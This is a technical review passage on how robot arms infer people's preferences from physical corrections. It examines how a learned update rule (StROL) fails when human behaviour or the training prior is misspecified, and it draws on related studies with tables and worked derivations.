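The two papers are consistent. Suppose a person with weight θ* pushes as if it were −θ*. In the normal model this is a bias of −2θ*, with a divergence of 2θ*²/s². The bound is then 4θ*², which equals the squared error. Hong and colleagues prove that a small divergence limits the error, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone can't show whether the divergence is small. So the designer has to assume something about how people act, or observe people whose rewards are already known.

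A learned rule relies on the second solution, which works only for people like those in training. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree, so they must share assumptions about reasonable behaviour that they did not learn from observation alone.

Schwarzer and colleagues describe a 2022 proof by Skalse and Abate that a robot with an incorrect model of behaviour almost always infers an incorrect reward function. If the robot assumes Boltzmann rationality, then even with unlimited data it learns the optimal behaviour only when people take the best action more often than any other. A person with an unsteady hand could meet this condition, but someone who always lifts the cup would not.

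This is also compatible with the bound, because Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward is correct, whereas Hong and colleagues ask how far off it is. The second question matters more for most robots, because no model of a real person will be exactly right. But Skalse and Abate's condition helps identify dangerous mistakes. An error that changes which action is most common is much worse than one that only makes people less consistent.

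### A known bias can help

*Human irrationality* separates how much a biased person reveals about their preferences from how much a robot loses by ignoring the bias. The paper models biased people by changing one part of the equation a perfect planner would solve. For example, some discount the future too steeply, while others expect good outcomes too often or mind losses more than they value gains. A robot uses exact Bayesian inference to work out which of several reward functions the person has.

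In 20 small random environments, the robot had to infer which of 64 reward functions a person had. Every type of bias except loss aversion had some setting at which the person's behaviour revealed more about their reward function than a perfectly rational person's did, provided the robot knew the bias and saw enough behaviour. Rational people with different reward functions can act identically, and a bias can make them act differently.

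In one driving example, a car has to merge between two others, and the robot considers four possible rewards for its driver that differ in how much the driver values speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, but one who plans only three or five steps ahead leaves the road to overtake if they value speed enough.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Similarity of inferred to true weights (1 is best) | Normalized return |
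|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log loss is the negative log of the probability the robot assigns to the true reward. Guessing among four equally likely rewards gives 1.386, so the robot learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. A log loss of 0.690 is about what the robot would get after narrowing the four rewards down to two. The other two columns come from a separate method that estimates a single set of weights. The most accurate weights did not produce the highest return, so here again parameter error does not reliably predict regret.

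Noise in people's behaviour can be informative about their rewards if it depends on what is at stake. Suppose one person would gain 0.15 in reward by pushing the arm, and another only 0.05. If both are perfectly rational, both always push. If both are Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, they push 82% and 62% of the time, and a robot that watched long enough could tell them apart. Noise of a fixed size, such as StROL's, does not vary with the reward in this way.

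None of this helps if the robot's model of the person leaves out the bias. In *Human irrationality*, a robot that assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational often did worse than if it had kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person in a maze goes for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further off. The robot treats this as evidence that the two rewards have similar value.

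More data can make the problem worse. If people's pushes have a noise of 0.5 and an unmodelled bias of 0.5, a robot that keeps a full probability distribution becomes steadily more confident in the wrong answer. The truth is about one standard deviation from its estimate after one push, and about five standard deviations away after 25 pushes.

In many cases, a robot given the type of a person's bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same was true of a robot that confused a steep discount with a fixed planning horizon, which are two kinds of short-sightedness. For someone designing simulated people, including a rough version of a common bias probably helps more than tuning the noise level precisely.

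### Options the person didn't have

A robot can misread people who make no mistakes if it is wrong about what else they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger packet in dull wrapping. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

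Freedman and colleagues tested this in four simulated mazes with lava. The simulated person picked the best path from one set of options, while the robot interpreted the choice using a different set. Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the right options, so it can be negative. The table covers 24 cases of each kind.

| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best path in either set? | Mean regret |
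|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the person has | Yes | 0.04 |
| More than the person has | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| More than the person has | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The first two rows are mirror images because swapping the robot's set with the person's set turns one kind of mistake into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is zero when each set is equally likely to be the robot's and the person would choose the same path from both.

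The last row has a far higher mean regret than the rest, although the median is zero in every row. A few large regrets produced the high mean, and the largest, 24.7, makes up half the total. In these cases, the person can choose only between two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the other bad path and assumes the person could have taken several shorter paths with less lava. The chosen path is the worst of the options the robot considers, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long walks.

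This can't happen if the robot's set includes everything the person could really do, since the path they rejected will then look worse than the one they chose. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options instead of too few. But extra options can still lead to regret. In another maze, the person took "goal" to mean the end, so they considered only paths that ended there. The robot's set also included a path that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the robot's regret was 0.666.

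A similar error could easily occur with a robot arm. If a seated person can push the arm sideways but can't reach high enough to press it down, a robot that assumes they can do both will take their sideways pushes as a sign that the height is fine. StROL's simulated people differ in how accurately they push, but none of them is unable to push in a particular direction.

### Learning a bias from examples

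Schwarzer and colleagues tested how well Supervised Reward Inference can learn a bias from its training data, without a model of it. A simulated robot arm had either to reach a point in space or to pick up an object and put it there. They trained and tested the network on five kinds of demonstration, three of which show the difference between noise and bias well:

- In noisy demonstrations, the arm reached for the goal but at each timestep had a fixed chance of moving towards a random place instead.
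- In offset demonstrations, the arm reached steadily for the wrong place. Its horizontal distance from a central point was a fixed multiple of the goal's, anywhere from 1 (no offset) to −1 (the mirror image).
- In gesture demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up.

Noise reduced performance gradually. The method still worked well when 87% of the movements were random, even with a single demonstration, perhaps because each demonstration lasted 150 timesteps and so still contained about 20 deliberate movements. With offset demonstrations, the method came close to the best possible performance as long as different goals led to different movements. This condition would fail only if the goal's horizontal position were multiplied by zero, because the arm would then reach for the same horizontal position whatever the goal.

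For gestures, Schwarzer and colleagues scored how close the object was to its goal over time, on a scale where 1 means it was at the goal throughout and 0 means it was no closer than at the start. A robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, compared with 0.903 for one trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less. However, they had no examples with known rewards to learn from, so the comparison shows the value of those examples as much as the value of the inference method.

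In a harder test, the arm started from a random position and drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal, though it sometimes couldn't reach part of the circle. In the reaching task, the method scored 0.812 after training on 80 goals and 0.930 after training on 1,280, close to the 0.957 achieved with the true rewards.

Most of the missing 0.118 came from small errors in the reward function, which can cause large mistakes when a robot tries to maximize the reward. Another version of the method predicted the position of the goal instead of a reward function and left the movement to a ready-made controller. It scored 0.927 with only 80 goals, so the network had decoded the mirrored circles well from few examples.

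In all these tests, new demonstrations contained the same kind of mistake as the training data. StROL also coped with a constant bias, but that bias had been included in its training. We can use the earlier robot with one reward weight to see what happens when a person has a habit that training left out. Its learned rule multiplies each push by 0.8, and a robot that ignored people altogether would have a squared error of 1.

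| How people push | Error if training left this out | Error if training included it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal push plus noise | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Constant bias of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Noise doubled | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Ideal push scaled down to a fifth, plus noise | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Noise only | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| Mirror image of the ideal push, plus noise | 3.40 | 0.20 |

The mirrored push does by far the most damage when the training data leave it out. It does none when they include it, because each preference still produces its own distinct push. Including doubled noise in the training data can't undo its damage, because the noise makes different preferences look alike.

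The scaled-down push is a bias that behaves like noise. The robot could in principle multiply the push by five, but that would also multiply the noise by five, so training on scaled-down pushes hardly helps. A rule that averaged ten of these pushes could reduce the error from 0.86 to 0.38. Averaging ten mirrored pushes would reduce the error to 0.02.

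## What happens when a person wants something the training prior made unlikely?

A learned rule can infer the wrong reward weights even from a perfect push if hardly anyone in the training population wanted what this person wants. The rule treats the unusual part of the push as noise and moves the estimate towards a preference from its training data. The effect is strongest when the training prior has narrow peaks, as StROL's priors may well have had.

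### A prior with two peaks

In a laptop example from Mehta and colleagues, the robot has a single reward weight. People with a weight of −1 want the arm to avoid passing over a laptop, and people with a weight of +1 want it to go straight to its goal. Suppose half the simulated people have each weight and the robot starts from 0. As before, u = θ* + n is the estimate that a push would produce under the gradient rule, and the noise n has a standard deviation of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person's weight is +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−8u)). Averaging +1 and −1 by their probabilities gives the best estimate:

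E[θ* | u] = tanh(u/0.25)

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. It is so steep here that a push of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.96.

The table shows how this rule performs for people with four different weights, only one of which occurred in training. The errors are average squared errors when pushes are noisy.

| True weight | Estimate from a perfect push | Error, learned rule | Error, gradient rule |
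|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

The learned rule cuts the error by almost three quarters for the people it was designed for. It is more accurate than the gradient rule for anyone whose weight is between about 0.65 and 1.5 in either direction, and less accurate for everyone else. It does poorly for someone with no preference, because random noise decides which peak the robot picks. More than half of this person's pushes give an estimate beyond ±0.83.

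How much these errors matter depends on the rest of the reward. If the robot moves its arm over the laptop whenever the inferred weight exceeds 0.5, inferring a weight of 1 when the true weight is 3 does no harm, even though this is the largest error in the table. But inferring 0.83 when the true weight is 0.3 sends the arm over the laptop against the person's wishes.

### How the estimate gets trapped

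Mehta and colleagues warn that a correction term with no limit may override the hand-written rule and confine the robot to the basins it learned, so that a person can't teach it anything outside them. They therefore keep the correction no larger than the gradient step.

In the two-peaked example, that limit reduces the error but can still leave the estimate stuck at twice the true weight. Suppose the network gets as close to the best estimate as the limit allows. A person with a weight of 0.3 makes a perfect push from 0. The network's target is 0.83, but it can add at most 0.3 to the gradient step of 0.3, so the estimate stops at 0.60. The person sees that the robot has gone too far and pushes back by 0.3, but the target is still 0.83, and the network's largest allowed correction cancels the push. The estimate stays at 0.60 however often the person tries again.

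For a person with a weight of 3, the first push takes the estimate to 1. The next perfect push would move the estimate by 2, but the network cancels that step too. A correction that cancels the gradient step has the same length as the step, so StROL's limit always allows it, and only a tighter limit would force the estimate to move.

With a real network, the estimate would probably still move slowly towards the person's true weight. StROL limits the correction with a function that approaches its maximum without reaching it, so the correction can't quite cancel a step. The simulations with a uniform prior also don't suggest that the estimate gets badly stuck, since StROL's regret there was similar to that of the untrained rules.

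### Why more corrections may not help

One might expect a wrong prior to matter less as a person gives more corrections. With exact Bayesian inference this is usually true. Go back to a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, with the same noise, and take a person whose weight is 2. After n corrections whose average is ū, the exact estimate is

4n ū/(4n + 1)

After n corrections, the estimate from exact inference falls short of the true weight by 2/(4n + 1) on average. Exact inference counts the prior once, giving it the same influence as a quarter of a correction.

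Unlike a rule with memory, a rule that uses only the latest push applies the whole prior again at every update. Its best estimate is still 0.8u on the fifth push, because it does not use the other four.

| Corrections | Average shortfall, exact inference | Average shortfall, unbounded rule without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

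When pushes are noisy, StROL's limit would reduce the 0.40 somewhat, because the limit blocks some of the corrections that pull the estimate back. With perfect pushes, the limit would make no difference, because the network can cancel every further step once the estimate reaches 1.6.

The rule without memory falls short because it shrinks the whole weight that a push points to, not just the step toward it. A rule that took 80% of each gradient step would also reach 1.6 after one perfect push, but after five it would be within 0.001 of the right weight.

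Which of these a network learns depends on how the designer generates the current estimate during training. If the program draws the estimate independently of θ*, it carries no evidence from earlier pushes, so the least-squares solution is to infer the weight from the latest push alone and shrink the result towards the prior mean every time. If the estimates come from simulated interactions, in which earlier pushes have moved them towards θ*, the network can learn to use them. To match exact inference, it would also need the number of earlier pushes as an input, because each new push should count for less, but StROL's network doesn't receive that number.

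StROL's training program seems most likely to draw the estimate independently, because each training example is a single push from a random state and not part of a longer interaction. This isn't confirmed, since Mehta and colleagues don't specify where the estimate comes from and VT-Collab's code page doesn't make it clear.

A test on a trained network would be more conclusive. One could take a network trained on the normal prior and compare its outputs for a push of 2 from an estimate of 0 and a push of 0.4 from an estimate of 1.6, both of which imply a weight of 2. If the network outputs 1.6 both times, it is not using any information from earlier pushes.

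Memory doesn't fully solve the problem, because exact inference can also get worse with more evidence. Under the two-peaked prior, five perfect pushes by a person with a weight of 0.3 move the exact estimate from 0.83 to 1.00. The prior gives every weight except −1 and +1 a probability of zero, so the evidence can only show which of the two is closer. If each peak instead has a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimate eventually recovers.

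| True weight | After 1 perfect push | After 5 | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 1.89 | 2.52 | 2.88 |

But few people would correct a robot arm 100 times. If someone gives up after five corrections, a preference the prior made very unlikely is almost as hard to teach as one it ruled out.

### A teacher who switches tasks

VT-Collab ran another test that might look like evidence on unexpected preferences. A simulated person corrected the robot arm five times, teaching one task with the first two corrections and a different task with the last three. VT-Collab reports that people could convey their preferences more efficiently with StROL than with the other rules, but it shows the results only in a chart and doesn't give the numbers.

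The person switched tasks during the interaction, which broke the assumption that a person wants the same thing throughout. This is not prior shift, because both tasks came from the training prior, so the network had been trained to recognize each one.

A rule without memory has an advantage in such a test. In the two-peaked example, suppose the person makes perfect pushes for +1 and then switches to −1.

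| Correction | Weight being taught | Exact inference | Unbounded rule without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Exact inference assumes the person's weight is fixed, so it treats the third push as a mistake and doesn't change its answer until the fifth. The rule without memory changes its answer at once. A rule could therefore do very well on this test because it ignores earlier pushes, which would also prevent it from ever learning a weight of 0.3. A more relevant test would give the simulated person a preference far from both peaks and plot the error after each of, say, 20 corrections. If the error levelled off well above zero, that would show that the rule was stuck and couldn't learn the preference.

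### How much a slightly wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on the damage for a learner that does keep a full posterior. The learner makes H decisions in a row and sees the reward of each. It uses Thompson sampling, which means that at each step it draws one possible world from its posterior and takes the best action for that world. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the assumed one, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Let B be the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. Then using the wrong prior changes the total expected reward by at most

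2H²εB

The proof first shows that the distance between the two priors' posteriors is at most 2ε on average over worlds drawn from the true prior, no matter how much the learner has observed. Thompson sampling bases each decision on a single draw from the posterior, so the chance that the wrong prior changes a given decision is also at most 2ε, and the chance that it changes any of H decisions is at most 2Hε. A changed sequence of decisions can lose at most B per step, or BH in total. Multiplying this loss by the probability of a change gives the bound, 2BH²ε.

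Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about H²ε/2 when B is 1, so no general bound could be much tighter. Their construction works only when there are many more actions than steps and ε is very small.

For a robot that gets five corrections, the bound is informative only if the prior is nearly right. With H = 5 and B = 1, no learner can lose more than 5, and the bound is 50ε, so it is uninformative once ε reaches 0.1. Two normal priors with the same spread have an ε of 0.1 when their means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation. A prior with exactly two possible weights and a uniform prior have an ε of 1, the maximum. Simchowitz and colleagues note that with a much longer horizon, the prior only needs to give the truth some tiny probability, because the data eventually outweigh the prior. The 100 pushes in the example above outweighed the prior in this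 way.

The theorem also assumes more than StROL provides. The learner's prior may be wrong, but its model of how observations arise must be correct, which for a robot means having the correct model of people's noise and bias. Simchowitz and colleagues extend the result to problems where the learner doesn't see the state of the world directly, so learning from pushes isn't automatically excluded. But small changes in the posterior must lead to proportionally small changes in the probabilities of actions. StROL has no posterior, and a robot that always takes the best path for its average estimate would break this condition anyway, since a tiny change in the estimate can switch it to a different path.

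The paper's remedy is to learn the prior from earlier tasks. In one simulation, the learner had ten steps per task and six actions, in two groups with strongly correlated rewards. A learner that estimated the prior soon outperformed one that kept a wrong prior. But a learner that estimated only the average rewards levelled off far below one that also estimated the correlations. After 5,000 tasks of exploration, the learner that estimated both performed almost as well as one given the true prior. For a robot, 5,000 tasks would mean 5,000 earlier users. The paper's guarantees also require four times as many tasks to halve ε.

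Even where the bound applies, it limits the average loss over the population, not each person's loss. Suppose 99% of real users have one of the two expected preferences and 1% have a weight of 3. Then ε is 0.01, and the average loss over five steps is at most 0.5. The people in the 1% could lose the full 5 every time and still add only 0.05 to that average.

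## Do results with simulated people carry over to real people?

StROL's main result carried over to real people. A network trained only on simulated people helped a robot arm learn from twelve real ones more accurately than two hand-written rules did. But the experiment provides little evidence about people whose preferences the training prior left out, and in recordings, people correcting other robots show habits that StROL's simulated humans don't have.

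### StROL's user study

Mehta and colleagues asked twelve people to correct a robot arm as it carried a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher of water on it. Each participant taught the arm three tasks:

1. Carry the cup to the plate, staying close to the table and away from the pitcher.
2. Do the same, but also turn the cup upright from a tilted start.
3. Keep the cup upright and move it away from the plate, the pitcher and the table.

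The training prior had three or four peaks, including peaks for the first two tasks but not the third. As with the simulated arm, the simulated people used in training had 25% noise and no bias. Participants taught every task with StROL, the one-at-a-time rule and MOF, in an order that varied from person to person. The study did not test the plain gradient rule.

VT-Collab published averages over all three tasks.

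| Rule | Regret | Time spent correcting |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.90 ± 1.13 | 2.50 ± 1.57 s |
| MOF | 2.42 ± 0.48 | 2.22 ± 1.53 s |
| StROL | 1.03 ± 0.08 | 1.38 ± 1.40 s |

StROL was significantly better than both other rules on both measures. The three rules also ranked in the same order on regret as they did with the simulated arm when people behaved as in training.

VT-Collab doesn't define its ± figures, which seem to be standard errors for regret and standard deviations for time. If the regret figures were standard deviations, the test statistic for the difference between rules would be above 60, but the paper reports 9.1, which fits standard errors for twelve people. The time figures make sense only as standard deviations. The standard errors for regret imply that participants' average regrets had a standard deviation of about 3.9 with the one-at-a-time rule and 0.3 with StROL,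 so StROL was much more consistent from person to person.

The correction times probably understate StROL's advantage, because some participants gave up on the other two rules after a few corrections. Their correction times were then short even though regret was high.

Participants also rated StROL as more intuitive and a better learner. This evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics imply, because the degrees of freedom show the analysis treated each person's ratings for three tasks as if they came from three different people.

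### How far the study tests prior shift

Only the third task tests an unexpected preference, and neither the paper's text nor VT-Collab's table gives its average regret. Each participant did each task once per rule, and regret can't be negative, so StROL's average on the third task was at most three times its pooled average of 1.03, or 3.09.

Given that limit, StROL could have done worse than MOF on this task. For example, if StROL's regrets on the three tasks were 0.2, 0.2 and 2.69, and MOF's were 3, 3 and 1.26, the averages would still be 1.03 and 2.42. The small spread between participants doesn't rule this out, since StROL could have done equally badly on the third task with every participant.

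The paper's scatter plot of regret against correction time, with a point for every participant and task, is evidence against such a split. Mehta and colleagues describe StROL's regret as consistently lower across all participants and tasks, though this isn't a test of the third task alone.

The third task is also only partly new. It has the same preferences as the second about keeping the cup upright and avoiding the pitcher, but the opposite preferences about the plate and the height. A rule that pulled every estimate towards the second task's weights would still get two of the four weights roughly right.

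Before each task, the arm played the ideal motion, so participants knew exactly what to teach. Mehta and colleagues had chosen the true weights themselves, so they could calculate regret. People teaching their own preferences could be harder to learn from, because they would have to work out what they want while holding the arm, and their mix of preferences might differ from the one the experimenters chose. The study therefore tests whether the simulated pushes resembled real ones closely enough, but it can't test whether the prior resembled what people want.

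The study with real people also doesn't test long interactions. The robot took two to four seconds to update its estimate after a correction, and participants spent only 1.38 seconds on average correcting it when it used StROL. Most of them probably gave too few pushes to show whether the estimate gets stuck when someone keeps teaching an unexpected preference.

As in the simulations, how much the mismatch hurts is unknown, because Mehta and colleagues don't report a second network trained with the third task in its prior. VT-Collab lists a training time of about 45 minutes for the user study, so most of the work in adding such a network would be bringing people back to use it.

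### When people step in

A simulated person in StROL's training data pushes from a randomly chosen state, whether or not the robot has been doing badly, but real people choose when to intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald examined this choice using recordings of 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and moved objects, and who could stop the arm at any time to correct it. The set of 876 corrections excludes any made in the last tenth of a motion, because the method needs some of the robot's planned path to compare with the correction.

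They trained networks to estimate how good the robot's behaviour seemed to the person at each moment. One network learned from what people did after stepping in, treating each point of the corrected motion as better than the matching point of the planned one. Another learned only from when people stepped in, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour had seemed a little worse at each timestep until then.

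The networks were tested on two tasks. The first was to infer where the person wanted the object to go, scored by the KL divergence from a narrow distribution around the true goal. The second was to predict how long it would be until the person stepped in.

| What the network learned from | Divergence from the true goal | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The correction | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
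| The timing | 0.16 | 0.94 s |

Timing alone therefore revealed a lot about the goal. StROL discards this information, because its update is zero whenever nobody touches the arm. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the order of the estimated values, predictions of the next intervention got significantly worse for five of the six methods they compared. People evidently respond to how the robot's behaviour develops over time, not just to how it looks at one moment.

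*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different design. Eight people with remote-control experience supervised simulated robots that were learning three manipulation tasks, and took over when they saw fit. The 24 runs contained about 200,000 timesteps. For each task, a separately trained expert controller estimated how close the robot was to success.

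The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people took over, but its recent progress differed. The best-fitting model predicts a takeover when the estimated value has fallen by more than 0.158 over nine timesteps, on a scale where success is worth about 1. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe people as stepping in when progress stalls, but the model would not predict a takeover if the value merely stopped rising.

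Even this model only partly predicts when people intervene. On new data, it flagged 61% of the timesteps at which people intervened, but only 17.5% of its flags were correct. A model based on the quality of the current action flagged 45% of the interventions, and 11% of its flags were correct.

Timing matters for a learned rule because it determines who pushes. In the example with one reward weight, the rule 0.8u is best if everyone in the population pushes. But suppose people tolerate a robot whose estimate is within 1 of their own weight, and push only when it is further off. Then only about a third of the population pushes, those with the strongest preferences. Their average squared weight is 2.5 instead of 1, so the learned rule's squared error for them is 0.26, slightly worse than the untrained rule's 0.25. Training made the rule worse for the people who push, even though the designer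 simulated the right population with the right noise.

### How good the corrections are

The gradient rule relies on each correction being better than what the robot would have done. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing each correction with the action the robot was about to take. The correction had the higher estimated value in 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, depending on the participant, so by this measure about 30% to 48% of a participant's corrections were no better than the robot's own action.

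Another measure divides the estimated number of steps needed to finish the task after a person's action by the number needed after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions 3.16. In 83% of interventions, the robot advanced more slowly than it would have under the expert controller, and in 30% it ended up further from success than it was when the person took over.

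The equipment explains part of this. Participants steered a simulated gripper with a three-dimensional mouse while watching two camera views, which is harder than pushing a robot arm by hand. The scores also come from a trained controller, whose estimates may be poor for ways of doing the task it never learned. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it ended up using, such as grasping an object from the other side.

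This is a problem for StROL's method, which gives everyone with the same preferences one ideal push and scatters their actual pushes around it. If half the people go left around the pitcher and half go right, their average push points straight at it. No single normal distribution describes both groups well, whatever its noise and bias. Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander players also made errors that depended on the situation.

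Teegavarapu and colleagues studied robots whose reward function was already known, so their results are about how people act, not what people want. The results can't show how much these habits would change an inferred reward.

### People the network has not met

Wang and Fitzgerald also tested whether a network trained on some people works for others. They compared two ways of dividing the corrections into training and test data. In one, the same person's corrections could appear in both. In the other, the test data came only from people whose corrections were not used in training.

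None of the five networks trained on such comparisons got significantly worse at inferring the goal with new people, although an adaptation of an earlier method did. Only the network trained on the corrections themselves got significantly worse at predicting interventions.

The difference between the two divisions roughly measures how much worse the network does on people it wasn't trained on, and a small difference is encouraging for designers who can collect real corrections. But the test is easy to pass. Each person supplied about seven of the 876 corrections, so removing one person hardly changes what the network learns. The new people also came from the same experiment, used the same robot and did the same kind of task, so they differed from the training population only as much as its members differed from one another. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use the inferred values to control a robot,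 so we don't yet know whether small errors in those values would cause regret.

### Which simulated person predicts the winner?

A simulation can identify the best method even if it gets some details of human behavior wrong. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested this by ranking six ways for a robot to learn from interventions. Four people supervised each method on two tasks, for 48 runs in total. Three kinds of simulated supervisor then did the same. One intervened after the robot lost progress, one when the robot's current action was poor, and one at random but as often as people did. All three made corrections of similar quality, using a partly trained controller that succeeded 50% to 70% of the time.

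The six methods ranked in the same order with the simulated supervisor that responded to progress as they did with real people, a match that a random order would have a 1 in 720 chance of producing. The other two simulated supervisors produced different orders. The one that intervened in response to poor actions favoured a method that imitates corrections, and the one that intervened at random times favoured a method that simply adds corrections to its training data.

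Changing only the timing of the simulated person's actions changed which methods looked good. StROL's simulations vary noise, bias and preferences, but not timing. But the ranking with real people is based on only four people, and another four might have produced a different one.

The quality of the corrections also mattered. In a further simulation, imitation was competitive when the supervisor's controller never failed, but fell behind as the controller got worse. A method can therefore do well in tests with error-free simulated people but work less well with real people.

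### Searching for realistic behaviour that causes failure

Raising a noise setting makes simulated people deviate at random, and most random deviations do little harm to a particular robot. Suppose a robot averages five pushes, each with a noise of 0.5. The average will be at least 0.5 too high only 1.3% of the time. A person whose every push is 0.5 too high causes that error every time, although each push on its own looks ordinary. A test with 100 noisy people would include about one such case, and averaging the results would hide it. Adding more noise would make large errors common, but it would also make the simulated people often push in ways that no real person would.

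He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, search for the harmful cases directly. Their method, RIGID, trains a simulated person to make the robot fail while still moving like a normal user. The robot in their experiments scratches an itch on a seated person's arm. Only the person knows where the itch is, so the robot has to infer this from how they move. The search works as follows:

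1. A simulated person and a robot learn the task together. He and colleagues then freeze the person and train a new robot to help them, which succeeds nearly 100% of the time.
2. They freeze this robot and train a second simulated person to maximize −R − λD. Here R is the reward the pair earns, and D measures how far the second person's movements differ from the original's.
3. Another network, the discriminator, estimates D. It learns to tell the second person's movements from 40 recordings of the original person.
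4. They repeat the training with different values of λ. When λ is zero, the simulated person only tries to cause failure. When it is very large, they copy the original.

Each run gives one point on a graph of harm against naturalness, where naturalness is the share of movements that the discriminator attributes to the original person. The outermost points form a frontier, which shows the worst behaviour found at each level of naturalness. The area under the frontier is a single score, and a smaller area means a more robust robot.

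The robot that almost never failed with its training partner failed often at naturalness levels between 0.4 and 0.8. Its area was 0.630, where lower is better. He et al. write that existing methods for making robots more robust improve on standard training, but only one of the two tested did so by this score. That method scored 0.584, but its success rate with ordinary behaviour fell to 83%. The other scored 0.668. Further training on failures that RIGID had found reduced the area to 0.473 and kept the success rate at 100%.

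To check the frontier against real behaviour, the researchers had eight newcomers use two of the robots in virtual reality, and one researcher tried to make the robots fail. All the resulting points lay below the frontiers, so the search had turned up more harmful behaviour than either the users or the researcher at the same level of naturalness. The robot with the larger area under its frontier was also easier for the researcher to break, and simply extending an arm sent it into an unstable spin. Fifteen other people compared movements with similar naturalness scores and judged them about equally close to the original recordings.

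The unlikely people in Hong and colleagues' proof mislead a robot while behaving almost as its model predicts. A search like RIGID could look for such people among STROL's users. A simulated teacher would choose pushes that increase regret, and a discriminator would compare those pushes with recorded corrections. Unlike a noise setting, which treats every direction of error alike, this teacher would learn which errors the correction term handles worst.

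The main weakness is how natural movement is defined. The 40 recordings came from a simulated person, so a high score means that a movement resembles the simulation's behaviour. The newcomers had also watched three successful runs and were told to move similarly in their own way, so, like StROL's participants, they knew what the designers expected. Someone with a tremor, or someone who flinches when a robot approaches, might fall outside the frontier. The discriminator also judges each moment without considering earlier ones, so the search can miss harmful patterns that develop over time.

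He et al. point out that the recordings could come from real people instead of simulated ones. They amount to ten minutes of interaction, which is little time compared with the 648 processor-core hours needed to compute each frontier.

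## What makes a learned rule depend less on its training distribution?

The most direct protection is to limit how far the network can move the robot away from its hand-written rule. StROL keeps the correction ĝ no longer than the gradient step g, so

g̃·g = ‖g‖² + ĝ·g ≥ ‖g‖² − ‖ĝ‖‖g‖ ≥ 0

The network therefore can't reverse the gradient step, whatever the training data.

This limit protects the hand-written rule, but does not always protect the person. If someone habitually makes the mirror image of the ideal push, the gradient step points the wrong way and the limit stops the network from reversing it. In the one-weight example, an unlimited rule trained on such people would have a squared error of 0.20. A limited rule could at best cancel every push, which would give a squared error of 1.

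### A tighter limit

Suppose the designer allows the correction to be only a fraction λ of the gradient step. With a learning rate of 1, a perfect push makes g equal to the error e, so the error left after the step is

e − (g + ĝ) = −ĝ

Every perfect push shrinks the error to at most λ times its previous size, however unlikely the person's preference was under the training prior. With λ = 0.5, five perfect pushes leave at most about 3% of the original error. StROL's limit of λ = 1 gives no such guarantee, so the estimate could get stuck at 1.6 for a person whose weight is 2. With λ = 0.2, the same person's first three pushes would move the estimate to 1.60, 1.92 and 1.98.

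The tighter limit does not worsen the estimate after the first push in that example, because the rule 0.8u corrects the push by only a fifth. It does more harm when the prior has two peaks. The best estimate after a push of 0.5 is then 0.96, but with λ = 0.2 the robot's estimate could not exceed 0.60.

VT-Collab varied λ, the weight of the correction relative to the hand-written rule, from 0 to 10 in the Robot simulation. At 0, the robot uses the gradient rule without correction. The test had a "best case", in which the prior and the human model were similar to those in training, and a "worst case", in which the prior was incorrect. The results are in a chart without a table of values, and Mehta and colleagues give qualitative advice. A correction that is too small has no significant effect, but they recommend a smaller λ when the robot lacks a reliable prior or human model.

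In the one-weight example, if λ rescales a correction that the network has already learned, the rule is (1 − 0.2λ)u.

| λ | Squared error, prior as in training | Squared error, prior mean moved to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 4.25 | 20.25 |

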